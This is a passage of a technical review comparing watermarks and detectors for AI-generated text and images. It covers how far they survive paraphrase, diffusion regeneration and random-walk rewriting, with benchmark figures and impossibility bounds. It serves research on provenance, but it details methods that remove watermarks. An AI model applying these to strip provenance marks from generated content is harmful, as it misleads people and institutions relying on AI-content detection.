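Krishna and colleagues also proposed a detector that adds no signal to the text. The company that runs the model stores every output. When someone submits a suspect text, the company finds the most similar stored output and attributes the text to its model if the similarity exceeds a threshold. On 300-token answers by GPT2-XL, this method caught 97.8% of the heavily paraphrased versions at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55.8% for the watermark. With 15 million stored outputs, it still caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages. The method needs about 50 words of text to search on, and with 20 it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

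Retrieval withstands paraphrase because it compares meaning, which a faithful rewrite has to keep, and it relies on no separate signal that a paraphraser could disturb. However, matching words worked better than matching meaning when Krishna and colleagues compared two search methods. BM25, which looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, scored 97.8%, against 87.7% for a search that compares embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). The gap widened to 95.2% against 75.4% when the store also held other models' answers to the same questions. Presumably BM25 relies mostly on names, numbers and technical terms. The meaning fixes these words, so a paraphraser has few alternatives to them.

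Retrieval detects one particular output. *WoE Wrote It?*, a 2026 paper on another watermark, uses a similarity scale on which unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two answers by one model to the same prompt scored only 0.13 against each other. A fresh answer from another model would probably not match anything in the store.

Retrieval is limited because it relies on matching meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues found that it caught nearly all AI-generated text after one paraphrase but only about 60% after five. They also point out that if someone asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the paraphrase goes into the company's database and the student's own essay will then match it. Shared content shows that two texts are related, but not which came first. Retrieval also requires the company to keep everybody's conversations,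 and it cannot cover models that people run on their own computers.

### Watermarks in sentence meaning

Semantic watermarks try to match the robustness of retrieval without needing a store of past outputs. SemStamp, the best known, applies the green list to sentences instead of tokens. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and random planes divide the vector space into regions. The preceding sentence and a secret key determine which regions are green. The language model generates candidates for the next sentence until one lands in a green region, and the detector later counts the sentences in green regions. A reworded sentence should stay near its original and usually in the same region. SemStamp's successor, k-SemStamp, replaces the random planes with clusters of similar sentences. SemStamp takes a lot of compute. In tests reported in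 *SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), it generated about 65 tokens for each one it kept.

Although this design puts the watermark in a sentence's meaning, Huo and colleagues point out that the detector needs the previous sentence to determine which regions were green. If a paraphraser merges, splits or moves sentences, the detector checks the wrong regions. PMark, a later scheme, ties the regions to a sentence's position in the text, and reordering defeats that too. Huo and colleagues' own scheme, SAMark, uses the same green region for a whole response, so each sentence provides evidence of the watermark on its own.

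*SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) drops the regions. The key determines one random direction in the embedding space. At each step the model writes 64 candidate sentences, and the sampler keeps the one that brings the sum of all the sentence vectors closest to that direction. The detector computes the same sum and measures its alignment with the direction. Shuffling intact sentences does not change the score, because a sum does not depend on order.

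### SynthID-Text

The watermark in widest commercial use, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, still works at the token level. It uses tournament sampling, which draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout among them, with pseudorandom scores deciding each match. The scores depend on a secret key and the last few tokens, and the detector checks whether the tokens in a text score unusually high. Unlike the green list, this method need not favour any word on average, because a word that wins after one phrase may lose after another.

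Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark in Claude models as a version of this scheme, introduced to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to that page, light editing probably leaves some of the mark in place, and a rewrite that replaces every word removes it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists paraphrase and translation among the reasons why text written by Claude may have no detectable mark. These cases show that the mark depends on which sampler picked the words, not on the ideas in the text.

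### The same rewrites for every scheme

Until recently, each scheme had its own tests, so their results could not be compared. Gumma and colleagues tested their own scheme and twelve earlier ones against the same four paraphrasers. The table gives a selection of their detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. The test texts were continuations of 500 news articles, generated by the small model Qwen3-1.7B. PEGASUS paraphrases one sentence at a time. DIPPER rewords and reorders whole passages. For the last column, a much larger model rewrote the text completely, with instructions to avoid the original's words where possible.

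| Scheme | What is marked | What the detector needs to read it | No rewrite | PEGASUS | DIPPER | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Tokens | Previous token | 99.6% | 80.4% | 45.4% | 10.6% |
| SynthID-Text | Tokens | Last few tokens | 99.8% | 59.2% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| SIR | Tokens | Meaning of preceding text | 98.8% | 86.0% | 69.0% | 26.8% |
| SemStamp | Sentence meaning | Preceding sentence | 98.2% | 72.4% | 31.0% | 8.8% |
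| k-SemStamp | Sentence meaning | Preceding sentence | 91.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| PMark | Sentence meaning | Position in the text | 98.6% | 81.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% |
| SAMark | Sentence meaning | Key alone | 86.2% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| SemField | Sentence meaning | Key alone | 97.2% | 93.0% | 87.6% | 71.4% |

The third column explains more of the pattern than the second. The carrier alone does not determine which schemes survive, since the sentence-level SemStamp did worse than the token-level KGW under every paraphraser, and k-SemStamp did worse still. SIR marks tokens, as KGW does, but chooses its green list from the meaning of the preceding text rather than the exact preceding token. It kept 69% detection under DIPPER, while KGW kept 45%. The two schemes differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that much of KGW's loss comes from broken seeds, with the marked tokens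 themselves still in place. SAMark and SemStamp both mark sentence meanings, but SAMark survived the full rewrite far better, and the main difference is that its detector does not depend on neighbouring sentences.

A signal can therefore be lost because the rewrite destroyed either the marked feature or the context the detector needs to interpret it. SemStamp's failure under a full rewrite is not evidence that the watermarked sentences changed in meaning.

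Huo and colleagues tested more cleanly whether a watermark is carried by a text's words or its meaning. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the same texts under two instructions, the second of which added that it should avoid the original's words and phrases. Both rewrites were supposed to preserve the meaning and differ only in the amount of rewording. On book passages by a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, detection of KGW fell from 64.0% under the first instruction to 34.4% under the second, while detection of SAMark fell only from 90.5% to 88.1%. This is the pattern expected if KGW's mark is carried by the words and SAMark's by the meaning. The same experiments confirm that a semantic design is not enough for a watermark to survive paraphrase. On web text from the same model, the plain instruction left KGW detectable 77.7% of the time, but SemStamp, a semantic watermark, only 28.6%.

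SynthID-Text did poorly in both comparisons. In that test on book passages, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 23.8% under the plain instruction and to 10.4% under the stricter one. Its longer seed is one likely reason. If each token had an independent 70% chance of surviving a paraphrase, 49% of pairs would survive intact, but only 17% of the five-token runs that a seed of four tokens would require. The scheme also trades robustness for quality by disturbing the model's choices less than KGW does, and an automated judge ranked its text above KGW's for quality on these passages.

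The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. SAMark scored 88% on the hardest rewrite in the paper that introduced it, but 60% on a similar rewrite in the paper that introduced SemField, and each paper ranks its own scheme first. Detection also depends on which model generated the text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark called WaterPark, in which KGW's detection rate under the same attack was 86% for one model's text and 33% for another's. In that benchmark, SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% under moderate paraphrase, and a single pass through ChatGPT brought all ten schemes below 30%.

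Tamim and Khan's experiment shows why the unparaphrased baseline matters. They report that paraphrase removed every KGW mark their detector had found, and 98.3% of the SynthID-Text marks. But before any paraphrase, their detectors had already missed 70% of the KGW texts and 80% of the SynthID-Text ones. Almost any edit would have removed marks that weak, and the result rests on only nine original texts for KGW and six for SynthID-Text.

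### Marks tied to the model's internals

Two other designs try to place the mark deeper in the model. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) steers a model's internal activations along a secret direction that represents some aspect of meaning, which is intended to help the mark survive rewording. Detecting the mark requires running the text back through the model and inspecting the activations. At equal fluency, the mark was never easier to detect than KGW, and it became as easy to detect only when the steering was strong enough to damage the writing.

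*WoE Wrote It?* links a watermark's green lists to the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. Paraphrase cut the detection rate to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another. The paper also paraphrased unmarked text, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of it, so the remaining detections came from the watermark.

Neither result is surprising, because the detector has no record of the activations or routing from the original run. It has to reconstruct them from the text, which the paraphraser has changed.

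### What marks in meaning require

Even the meaning-based watermarks weaken. In one of Gumma and colleagues' tests, the full rewrite lowered the average SemField score from 4.4 to 3.1, still above the threshold of about 2.6. An embedding only approximates meaning, so it shifts somewhat when the words change, and a full rewrite may also move content between sentences.

A semantic watermark also requires some freedom in what the text says. A story can continue in many ways, so the sampler can pick a sentence whose meaning fits the key, but a translation must convey one fixed message. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that SemStamp performed weakly on tasks such as translation even without paraphrasing. Token-level watermarks have the same problem with code, but in translation they can still use the choice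 among synonyms.

*SemTrace* (2026) takes the idea of watermarking meaning furthest by encoding the mark in a document's factual claims. Each bit of the mark has two alternative facts, and the detector checks which of the two a later text implies. A faithful rewrite has to keep these facts, so it also keeps the mark.

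## Do image watermarks survive purification and regeneration?

Faint image watermarks usually disappear when a generative model redraws the picture, while some stronger ones survive. In the standard test, researchers add noise to a watermarked image and have a model rebuild it. At low noise, this is the counterpart of a paraphrase. Researchers also call this process *purification* because they first used it to remove small changes meant to fool classifiers from images. They now use it against backdoor triggers too.

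### How a model rebuilds a noisy picture

Zhao and colleagues describe the whole family of methods with one formula, x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + noise), which has three steps:

1. An encoder φ turns the marked image x_w into a list of numbers, its *latent* representation. In the simplest case φ does nothing, and the numbers are the pixel values.
2. The tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number.
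3. A model A removes the noise and turns the result back into an image.

An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that rebuilds it. Passing an image through one is a mild regeneration, because the decoder fills in the detail that compression dropped. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise, and it purifies an existing image by adding some noise and then removing it. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion remove noise from an autoencoder's compressed version of the image rather than from the pixels.

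In a diffusion model, the noised latent is

z = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · ε,

where z₀ is the original latent, ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. Up to scale, this is the same as adding noise with σ = √((1 − α)/α). At α = 1 the model gets the picture back unchanged, mark included, and at α = 0 it gets pure noise, so both the mark and the picture are lost. Informative tests lie in between. Zhao and colleagues used σ from 0.10 to 0.57, which corresponds to α from 0.99 down to about 0.75. As the noise rises, texture changes first, then small objects and faces, and finally the layout.

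### What no detector can do after the noise

The same work contains a guarantee. Let Δ be the distance between the marked and unmarked versions of an image, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixel values. Let L be the factor by which the encoder stretches or shrinks that difference. The two latents are then at most LΔ apart. After noise of scale σ, any detector with false-positive rate ε misses at least a share

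Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − LΔ/σ)

of marked images, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The proof reduces detection to telling two bell curves apart. The noisy latent is a single draw from one of two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ, whose centres are at most LΔ apart, or LΔ/σ standard deviations. Only the draw's position along the line between the centres helps to show which distribution it came from, so the best a detector can do is set a threshold on that position. The rebuilding step cannot restore what the noise has hidden, for the same reason that a paraphraser cannot add to a hidden message.

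For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the unmarked curve. If LΔ/σ = 1, about 91% of the marked curve lies below the threshold, so no detector can catch more than about 9% of marked images. This limit rises to 37% at LΔ/σ = 2 and 95% at LΔ/σ = 4, where the guarantee barely restricts detection.

A second theorem concerns the quality of the rebuilt image. If noise makes the marked and unmarked images indistinguishable to a model, the model must rebuild both about equally well. For example, if σ = LΔ and the model fails on one unmarked image in 10,000, it fails on at most about 2.7% of marked images.

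The guarantee is therefore useful only when a mark changes pixels slightly. A mark that moves the horizon or puts a rider on the other side of the picture changes nearly every pixel, so Δ is very large, and noise strong enough to hide the mark would also destroy the picture. The bound then can't show that the mark is removed, but that doesn't prove the mark survives.

Even for faint marks, the bound is a poor guide to the noise level at which a detector fails. If a mark changes each of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256 image by 1% of the brightness range, Δ is 4.4. With no encoder to shrink that difference, bringing LΔ/σ down to 1 would take noise with a standard deviation over four times the brightness range, which would destroy the picture. Real detectors fail at much lower noise levels because they have to find the mark without the original image, while the theorem also covers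 an ideal detector that knows both versions. The theorem does not strictly cover variational autoencoders, because their noise depends on the image, but in tests they remove faint marks very well.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived a similar bound for whole distributions of images. Let W be the smallest average distance the marked images would have to move for their distribution to match that of the unmarked images. The share of marked images a detector misses plus the share of unmarked images it wrongly flags is then at least 1 − erf(W/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. At W/σ = 1 the two errors add up to at least 62%, the same minimum that Zhao and colleagues' formula gives. W suits marks added during generation, where a marked image has no unmarked original. Because W is hard to compute, Saberi and colleagues instead used the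 average distance between paired images, which is never smaller than W.

### Three places to put an image mark

*StegaStamp* adds its mark to a finished image. One neural network adds a faint pattern that encodes a string of bits, and another reads the string back. Both networks were trained on images with simulated distortions so that the mark would survive printing and photographing. This robustness requires a stronger pattern. Zhao and colleagues measured the pattern's strength with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score that is higher when two images match more closely pixel by pixel. StegaStamp scored 28.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about ten brightness levels out of 255. Three fainter marks scored between 39 and 42, or two to three levels. Regeneration removed those three from over 99% of images, but removing StegaStamp took a diffusion model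 and a lot of noise.

*Stable Signature* fine-tunes the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every image it produces contains a watermark. Regeneration removes the watermark by recreating the image's fine detail with a different decoder. In *Invisible Watermarks*, Hwang, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that after one regeneration, the detector caught none of these images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an overall measure of image quality barely changed.

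*Tree-Ring* adds its watermark earlier still, to the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The scheme uses a Fourier transform to describe that noise as a sum of waves, writes a pattern of concentric rings into the low-frequency ones, and transforms the result back. The model then generates a picture as usual. To find the watermark, the detector encodes the picture, runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the initial noise, and measures how far the estimate is from the ring pattern. The estimate is never exact, partly because the detector does not have the prompt.

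The initial noise strongly influences composition, so a Tree-Ring image can look quite different from the unmarked image that the same prompt would have produced. It can still fit the prompt just as well. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), which introduced the scheme, reports an automatic score for how well images match their prompts of 0.364 with the watermark and 0.363 without it. Zhao and colleagues regenerated Tree-Ring images at one moderate noise level and still detected the watermark in at least 99.8% of them, at a 1% false-positive rate. They concluded that such "semantic" watermarks were a promising alternative to pixel-level ones.

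### The WAVES benchmark

An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, tested all three schemes against the same alterations, using three datasets of 5,000 images each and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They regenerated images at five noise levels, using an older version of Stable Diffusion than the one that produced them. They also regenerated images two or four times in a row, with less noise per round. They combined eight quality measures into one damage scale, on which 0.1 marks the mildest tenth of all the alterations they tested and 0.9 the harshest tenth. The table gives averages over the strengths tested.

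| Alteration | Tree-Ring detected | Stable Signature detected | StegaStamp detected | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder of the Stable Diffusion type | 99.0% | 21.7% | 100.0% | 0.21–0.24 |
| Autoencoder built for image compression | 83.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 0.34–0.35 |
| One diffusion regeneration | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Two rounds | 51.0% | 0.1% | 94.1% | 0.33–0.37 |
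| Four rounds | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 0.44–0.48 |
| Rotation by 9 to 45 degrees | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 0.62–0.65 |

Diffusion regeneration removes the Stable Signature watermark, as expected from its design, because regeneration replaces the output of the decoder that embeds the watermark. StegaStamp's watermark mostly survives even four rounds of regeneration, which considerably damage the image.

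*WAVES* notes that its Tree-Ring result contradicts that of Zhao and colleagues. Even the mildest diffusion regeneration in the benchmark brought detection below 95%. Differences between the tests could explain the conflict, since the benchmark allowed a tenth as many false positives, covered several noise levels instead of one, and used a different model to rebuild the images. Zhao and colleagues' result is best read as showing that Tree-Ring survives one moderate regeneration under a lenient threshold.

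Saberi and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they purified images with a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Tree-Ring proved strongly robust, while StegaStamp weakened at higher noise levels, which could also leave visible artefacts. Their distance measurements, which Hwang and colleagues reprint, may explain why. On average, StegaStamp moves an image by 17 units in pixel space and 118 in latent space, while Tree-Ring moves it by 118 in pixel space and 53 in latent space. In both studies, the mark that weakened more was the one with the smaller displacement in the space where noise was added, as the bounds would suggest. Two schemes are limited evidence, and the latents came from different autoencoders. Still, a claim that a mark "survives regeneration" is incomplete unless it specifies the space and the amount of noise.

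### Newer marks and tests

Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, tested six watermarks added during image generation, including Tree-Ring and Stable Signature. On images from one set of 1,000 prompts, average detection at a false-positive rate of 1% fell from 97% to 51% after one diffusion regeneration and to 42% after repeated regeneration. Results varied widely between schemes, and Gaussian Shading withstood almost every alteration in the study, including regeneration. Gaussian Shading and Tree-Ring both mark the initial noise, but Tree-Ring concentrates its pattern in a small group of frequencies. Gaussian Shading spreads a message over the entire latent, and each bit determines which part of the bell curve a noise value comes from.

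In the same experiment, one regeneration brought the PSNR to 21.7 decibels and repeated regeneration brought it to 20.1, which correspond to typical differences of about 21 and 25 brightness levels per pixel value. An automatic quality rating that did not use the originals barely changed, from 0.87 before regeneration to 0.84 after one regeneration and 0.86 after repeated regeneration. Because the regenerated images still looked good but were no longer close copies, a tester who checks only how the output looks could mistake a partly new image for a faithful rewrite. By comparison, a plain pass through an autoencoder kept the PSNR at 33.1 decibels and left the Tree-Ring watermark detectable in every image.

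Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, argue that marks in the latents have a built-in weakness. To read such a mark, the detector must encode the picture and run the diffusion process backwards, and both steps can amplify small differences. Let r be the error in the recovered mark before anyone has altered the image, K the combined amplification of generating an image and inverting it, and L_T the factor by which an alteration stretches differences between images. For alterations below a certain size, the recovered mark then lies within

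K(1 + L_T)r

of the true one. Detection is certain if this is below the detector's threshold R. A lower false-positive rate requires a smaller R, so it leaves less room for alterations.

This argument shows only that latent marks lack a guarantee. They may still work, because the formula gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller. Yeh and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer marks added after generation. Gaussian Shading's record is evidence against such a general conclusion, as are the mixed results for marks added after generation, since StegaStamp survives regeneration and fainter ones mostly don't. A mark's strength and how widely it is spread seem to matter at least as much as when it is added.

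A mark's survival may not depend only on whether it sits in fine or coarse detail, either. *SpecGuard* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2025) hides a message in the finest detail of a finished image, which a diffusion model redraws first, and reports that the message resists regeneration. If other groups confirm this, a strong enough signal and a well-trained decoder can make up for such a vulnerable location.

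### SynthID for images

Unlike SynthID-Text, Google's SynthID image watermark is added to a finished picture and can mark the output of any generator. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. They aimed for the watermark to survive everyday handling such as compression, resizing and filters. They treat deliberate removal as a separate security problem, which they say no system can solve perfectly. Google ran the published tests itself, on a variant for outside partners.

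Independent evidence is scarce. *MarkNull* (2026) reports a test on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3, with Google's Gemini assistant as the detector. The SynthID-Image mark withstood one of the methods tried but failed under stronger changes to the image's latent representation. In a sample of 20, even finding no marks at all would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. The test therefore shows that SynthID-Image can fail but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often.

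An image can also lose its watermark and still be recognisable as generated. *Beyond Generation* (2026) describes tests on faces generated by Gemini. Gemini still classified every image as AI-generated after a reconstruction had neutralised SynthID and the visible logo was gone. The generator may leave other traces that outlast the watermark. But the reconstruction probably amplified structural artefacts, as the paper acknowledges, so Gemini may partly have been recognising the reconstruction. Putting real photographs through the same process would help separate the two explanations.

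### Meaning or coarse structure

The benchmark's rotation results show that the Tree-Ring and StegaStamp detectors depend on where things are in the image. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after being rotated by 20 degrees, yet rotation reduced detection of both marks more than four rounds of regeneration did. Rotating the picture back might well restore much of the mark, so rotation need not destroy it. Regeneration at moderate noise leaves objects and large areas of colour in place, which is enough for the detectors to work. A mark's survival through regeneration therefore does not establish that it lies in what the picture shows.

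Tree-Ring's designers chose circular patterns partly so that rotation would leave them unchanged. However, when Hwang and colleagues reproduced the scheme and rotated the images by 75 degrees, the detector's AUC was 0.46, no better than guessing, compared with the 0.94 originally reported. They suggest that rotating an image does not simply rotate its latent representation. Yeh and colleagues also found that rotating an image by only five degrees moved the recovered pattern away from the true one.

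Aistov and colleagues located the Tree-Ring mark more directly. When they used a Fourier transform to replace a limited set of broad waves in the image's latent representation, detection dropped to 0.1%. When they replaced latent values directly, without the transform, the detector still found the mark in every image. So the mark lies in coarse patterns that extend across the whole picture rather than in a single object or area.

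The word "semantic" means something different for images than for text. In a text scheme such as SemField, the key influences what the sentences say. In Tree-Ring, the prompt largely fixes the subject, and the mark affects choices that the prompt leaves open. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the marked and unmarked images both show an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park, but their compositions differ. A caption such as "an astronaut riding a horse" fits both images, so it can't be used to tell which one has the mark.

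Regenerating from a caption alone would test this directly. One model would describe each image in words, and a second model, with no watermark of its own, would draw a new picture from the description. StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring watermarks should all vanish. A caption would not record the tiny changes in brightness that make up a StegaStamp pattern or the initial noise that carries Tree-Ring, and Stable Signature would be lost because the new picture comes from another decoder. *Removing Watermarks with Partial Regeneration using Semantic Information* (2025) comes closest to this test. After its method redrew part of each picture using information about the content, the average p-value for Tree-Ring was above 0.05, so on average the detector no longer found significant evidence of a watermark.

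More detailed captions might preserve some trace of the watermark. "The rider is on the left, facing a red cliff" records part of the layout, which the initial noise helped to determine. A tester could compare short captions with ones that describe positions and colours, and train a new classifier to tell pictures redrawn from marked images from those redrawn from unmarked ones. If accuracy rose above chance only for the detailed captions, the mark would have influenced the layout in ways that words can describe. If it stayed at chance, the image generator might have ignored the details, as happened when Tao and colleagues tried to identify caption authors from generated pictures. The experiment therefore needs a comparison set with a signal that is certainly in the content, such as a red kite in every sky. If the kites survive redrawing and the watermark does not, the tester can be fairly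 confident that the caption did not carry the mark.

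## Can any watermark survive every rewrite that keeps quality?

No watermark can survive every rewrite that keeps quality if the rewriter can make small changes to an output, judge whether its quality has held up, and repeat this for long enough. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved a theorem to this effect that covers both text and images and holds even when the detector's key is secret. Later experiments cast doubt on how often the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

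The theorem concerns what Zhang and colleagues call *strong* watermarks. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. A strong one would resist every change that someone with limited computing power could make without seriously reducing quality. Quality here means how well an output answers the prompt, so a rewrite can change the meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, a different essay that would earn the same grade counts as equal in quality.

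### A random walk among good answers

Picture every possible answer to a prompt as a point, with a line between two points if one small change, such as replacing a few words, turns one answer into the other. The rewriter starts at the watermarked answer and makes a random small change. If the new answer is at least as good as the original, the rewriter keeps it, and otherwise goes back and tries again. Repeating this produces a random walk among good answers. The proof relies on five assumptions:

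1. The rewriter has a reliable judge of quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could itself be the judge.
2. A random small change keeps the quality with at least some fixed probability, ε_pert. This can be well below one half, since the judge catches the failures.
3. The good answers are connected. From any one of them, a chain of small changes leads to any other without the quality dropping on the way. The walk also must not be locked into a repeating cycle.
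4. The walk forgets its starting point within a feasible number of steps, called the mixing time.
5. For any fixed answer, a detector with a randomly drawn key flags it with probability at most ε_pos, the false-positive rate.

If the good answers are connected, the walk's position settles into the same probability distribution wherever it starts. That distribution does not depend on the watermark's key, because neither the small changes nor the judge uses the key. The detector therefore flags the final answer about as rarely as it flags unmarked text. The basic theorem assumes connection only at quality levels from the median upwards, so it guarantees success in about (1 − ε_pos)/2 of cases, which is 49.5% when the false-positive rate ε_pos is 1%. Assuming connection at lower levels too raises the guarantee to close to 99%. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the mixing time divided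 by ε_pert.

An invented example shows how the walk erases a watermark. Suppose a text has 100 places where either of two synonyms fits. A secret key makes one word in each pair green, and the sampler has picked the green word 90 times. That is 40 more than expected by chance, which is a z-score of 8 because the standard deviation is 5. Each step of the walk picks a place at random and chooses between its two words by coin toss. The chance that a place remains untouched after t steps is 0.99^t, so the expected excess falls to 40 × 0.99^t. The expected z-score is about 2.9 after 100 steps, 1.1 after 200 and 0.4 after 300.

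How quickly the walk loses its dependence on the starting text depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of step probabilities, which is 0.99 in the example. The closer it is to 1, the longer this takes. Real text has far more possible versions than the example, and its words depend on one another. Nobody can compute the eigenvalue for real text, because the matrix would need a row for every acceptable answer.

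The theorem does not establish how much change removes a mark. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, derived such a threshold for watermarks that encode a string of symbols. If each symbol has q possible values, no detector with a low false-positive rate can withstand independent changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. For bits the limit is one half, because flipping each bit with probability one half leaves a purely random string. The limit is tight, since codes exist that withstand changes to any smaller fraction. The proof needs no judge of quality, but it does not establish whether a rewrite that keeps quality can reach the threshold. For one recent image watermark, cropping and resizing the picture was enough to reach it.

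### How small rewrites add up to regeneration

Each step of the walk is close to a faithful rewrite, since it changes only a few words. But once the walk has run long enough that its output depends on the prompt and not on the original answer, that output is by definition regenerated from the prompt alone.

The walk can drift from the original meaning only because individual steps do not preserve meaning exactly. Small changes in meaning can add up over a series of near-synonyms. A writer might replace "cheap" with "inexpensive", then with "modest", then with "humble". Each replacement could pass in some sentence, but "cheap" and "humble" mean different things.

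The theorem therefore does not rule out a watermark that survives every faithful rewrite. If the judge also rejected any answer that changed the original's meaning, a mark in the choice of facts or the order of events would remain. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes a scheme with roughly this aim. Like SemField, it uses a secret key to choose among candidates by meaning, but its candidates are whole outputs. A walk that is free to change the meaning could still remove the watermark.

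Some prompts have only one acceptable answer, such as a set of equations with one solution and one required format, so a random walk between acceptable answers is impossible. Zhang and colleagues point out that watermarking is impossible there too.

### Testing the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues tested the walk on three text watermarks, using a weaker model to make the changes. Average detection scores fell below a lenient threshold that allows 5% false positives, and GPT-4 rated the final texts only slightly worse than the originals. They concluded that their assumptions about the judge and the small changes typically hold in practice.

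In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion on a larger scale. They had Llama-3.1-70B write 270 watermarked texts from open-ended and specific prompts in education, journalism and creative writing. Each text carried one of three watermarks: KGW, SIR, or Adaptive, which marks only the places where the model has many plausible next words. The researchers then ran walks of 100 to 1,000 steps with seven kinds of change, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents.

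To test whether a walk's result still depended on its starting answer, the researchers took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B identified the right origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests. Two stronger models resolved the cases where it had answered inconsistently, which brought the total to 100%.

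The best automated judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4% when compared with people on 795 edited texts (F1 balances wrong approvals against missed good texts, and 100% is perfect). It was too expensive for long walks, so they used a cheaper judge that scored 69.8%. Small errors accumulate over a walk. If each accepted change had an independent 2% chance of doing damage that the judge missed, only about 5% of walks would get through 150 changes undamaged.

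The walks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Human reviewers compared a sample of the successful results with the originals and judged about 40% of them at least as good, which lowers the estimated success rate to 10.5%. This average includes kinds of change that almost never worked. With the most effective kind for each watermark, the estimate is 18% for Adaptive, 23% for KGW and 49% for SIR. These figures are rough because reviewers saw at most 20 texts per combination.

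The tracing test is weaker evidence for watermarks than its perfect score suggests. Two answers to "write a 500-word news article" may report different events, so a reader can match a rewrite to its source by the event even if every sentence is new. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' results, a quarter of the walks lost the watermark while all of them remained traceable. Rewriting a text until nothing links it to its source is enough to remove any watermark, but a watermark in the wording can disappear much sooner.

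The experiments refute the claim that the walk was an efficient and dependable way to remove these watermarks with the tools available at the time. One kind of document-level change took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps. The experiments do not refute the theorem, which is conditional on its assumptions, or set a lasting limit on what such walks can do. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and acknowledge that better ones could make the walks viable. The method can also improve. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) found that the original image version of the walk was inefficient and that a redesigned version worked far better with a fraction of the resources.

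### Islands and judges that cannot exist

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small edits can turn any good answer into any other without losing quality along the way. They ask how one could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits while keeping every intermediate version a good story. The halfway versions would probably be incoherent, so it may be impossible. Larger edits, or brief drops in quality, might make it possible.

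Even where islands exist, they protect only certain watermarks. A walk confined to one story can still change most of its wording, so a mark in word choice would fade. A mark would last only if the key had influenced which island the text was on, for example by selecting the plot, which would again put the mark in the meaning.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that a universal judge of code cannot exist, because it would have to decide whether any given program behaves as requested, and the halting problem shows that no algorithm can do this in general. This rules out a perfect judge for all programs. But some changes, such as consistently renaming a variable, are known in advance to preserve what a program does, so they need no judge. Such changes can erase a mark in the variable names, though they can reach only a small part of the space of good programs.

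This matters only when the watermarked model is better than any unmarked model the rewriter can use. A rewriter with an equally good unmarked model could ignore the marked answer and ask that model for a new one, which would have no watermark.

### How well any detector can tell AI text from human text

Detectors that look for AI text without a watermark face a different limit. Sadasivan and colleagues express it through the *total variation distance* (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every detector,

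AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier.

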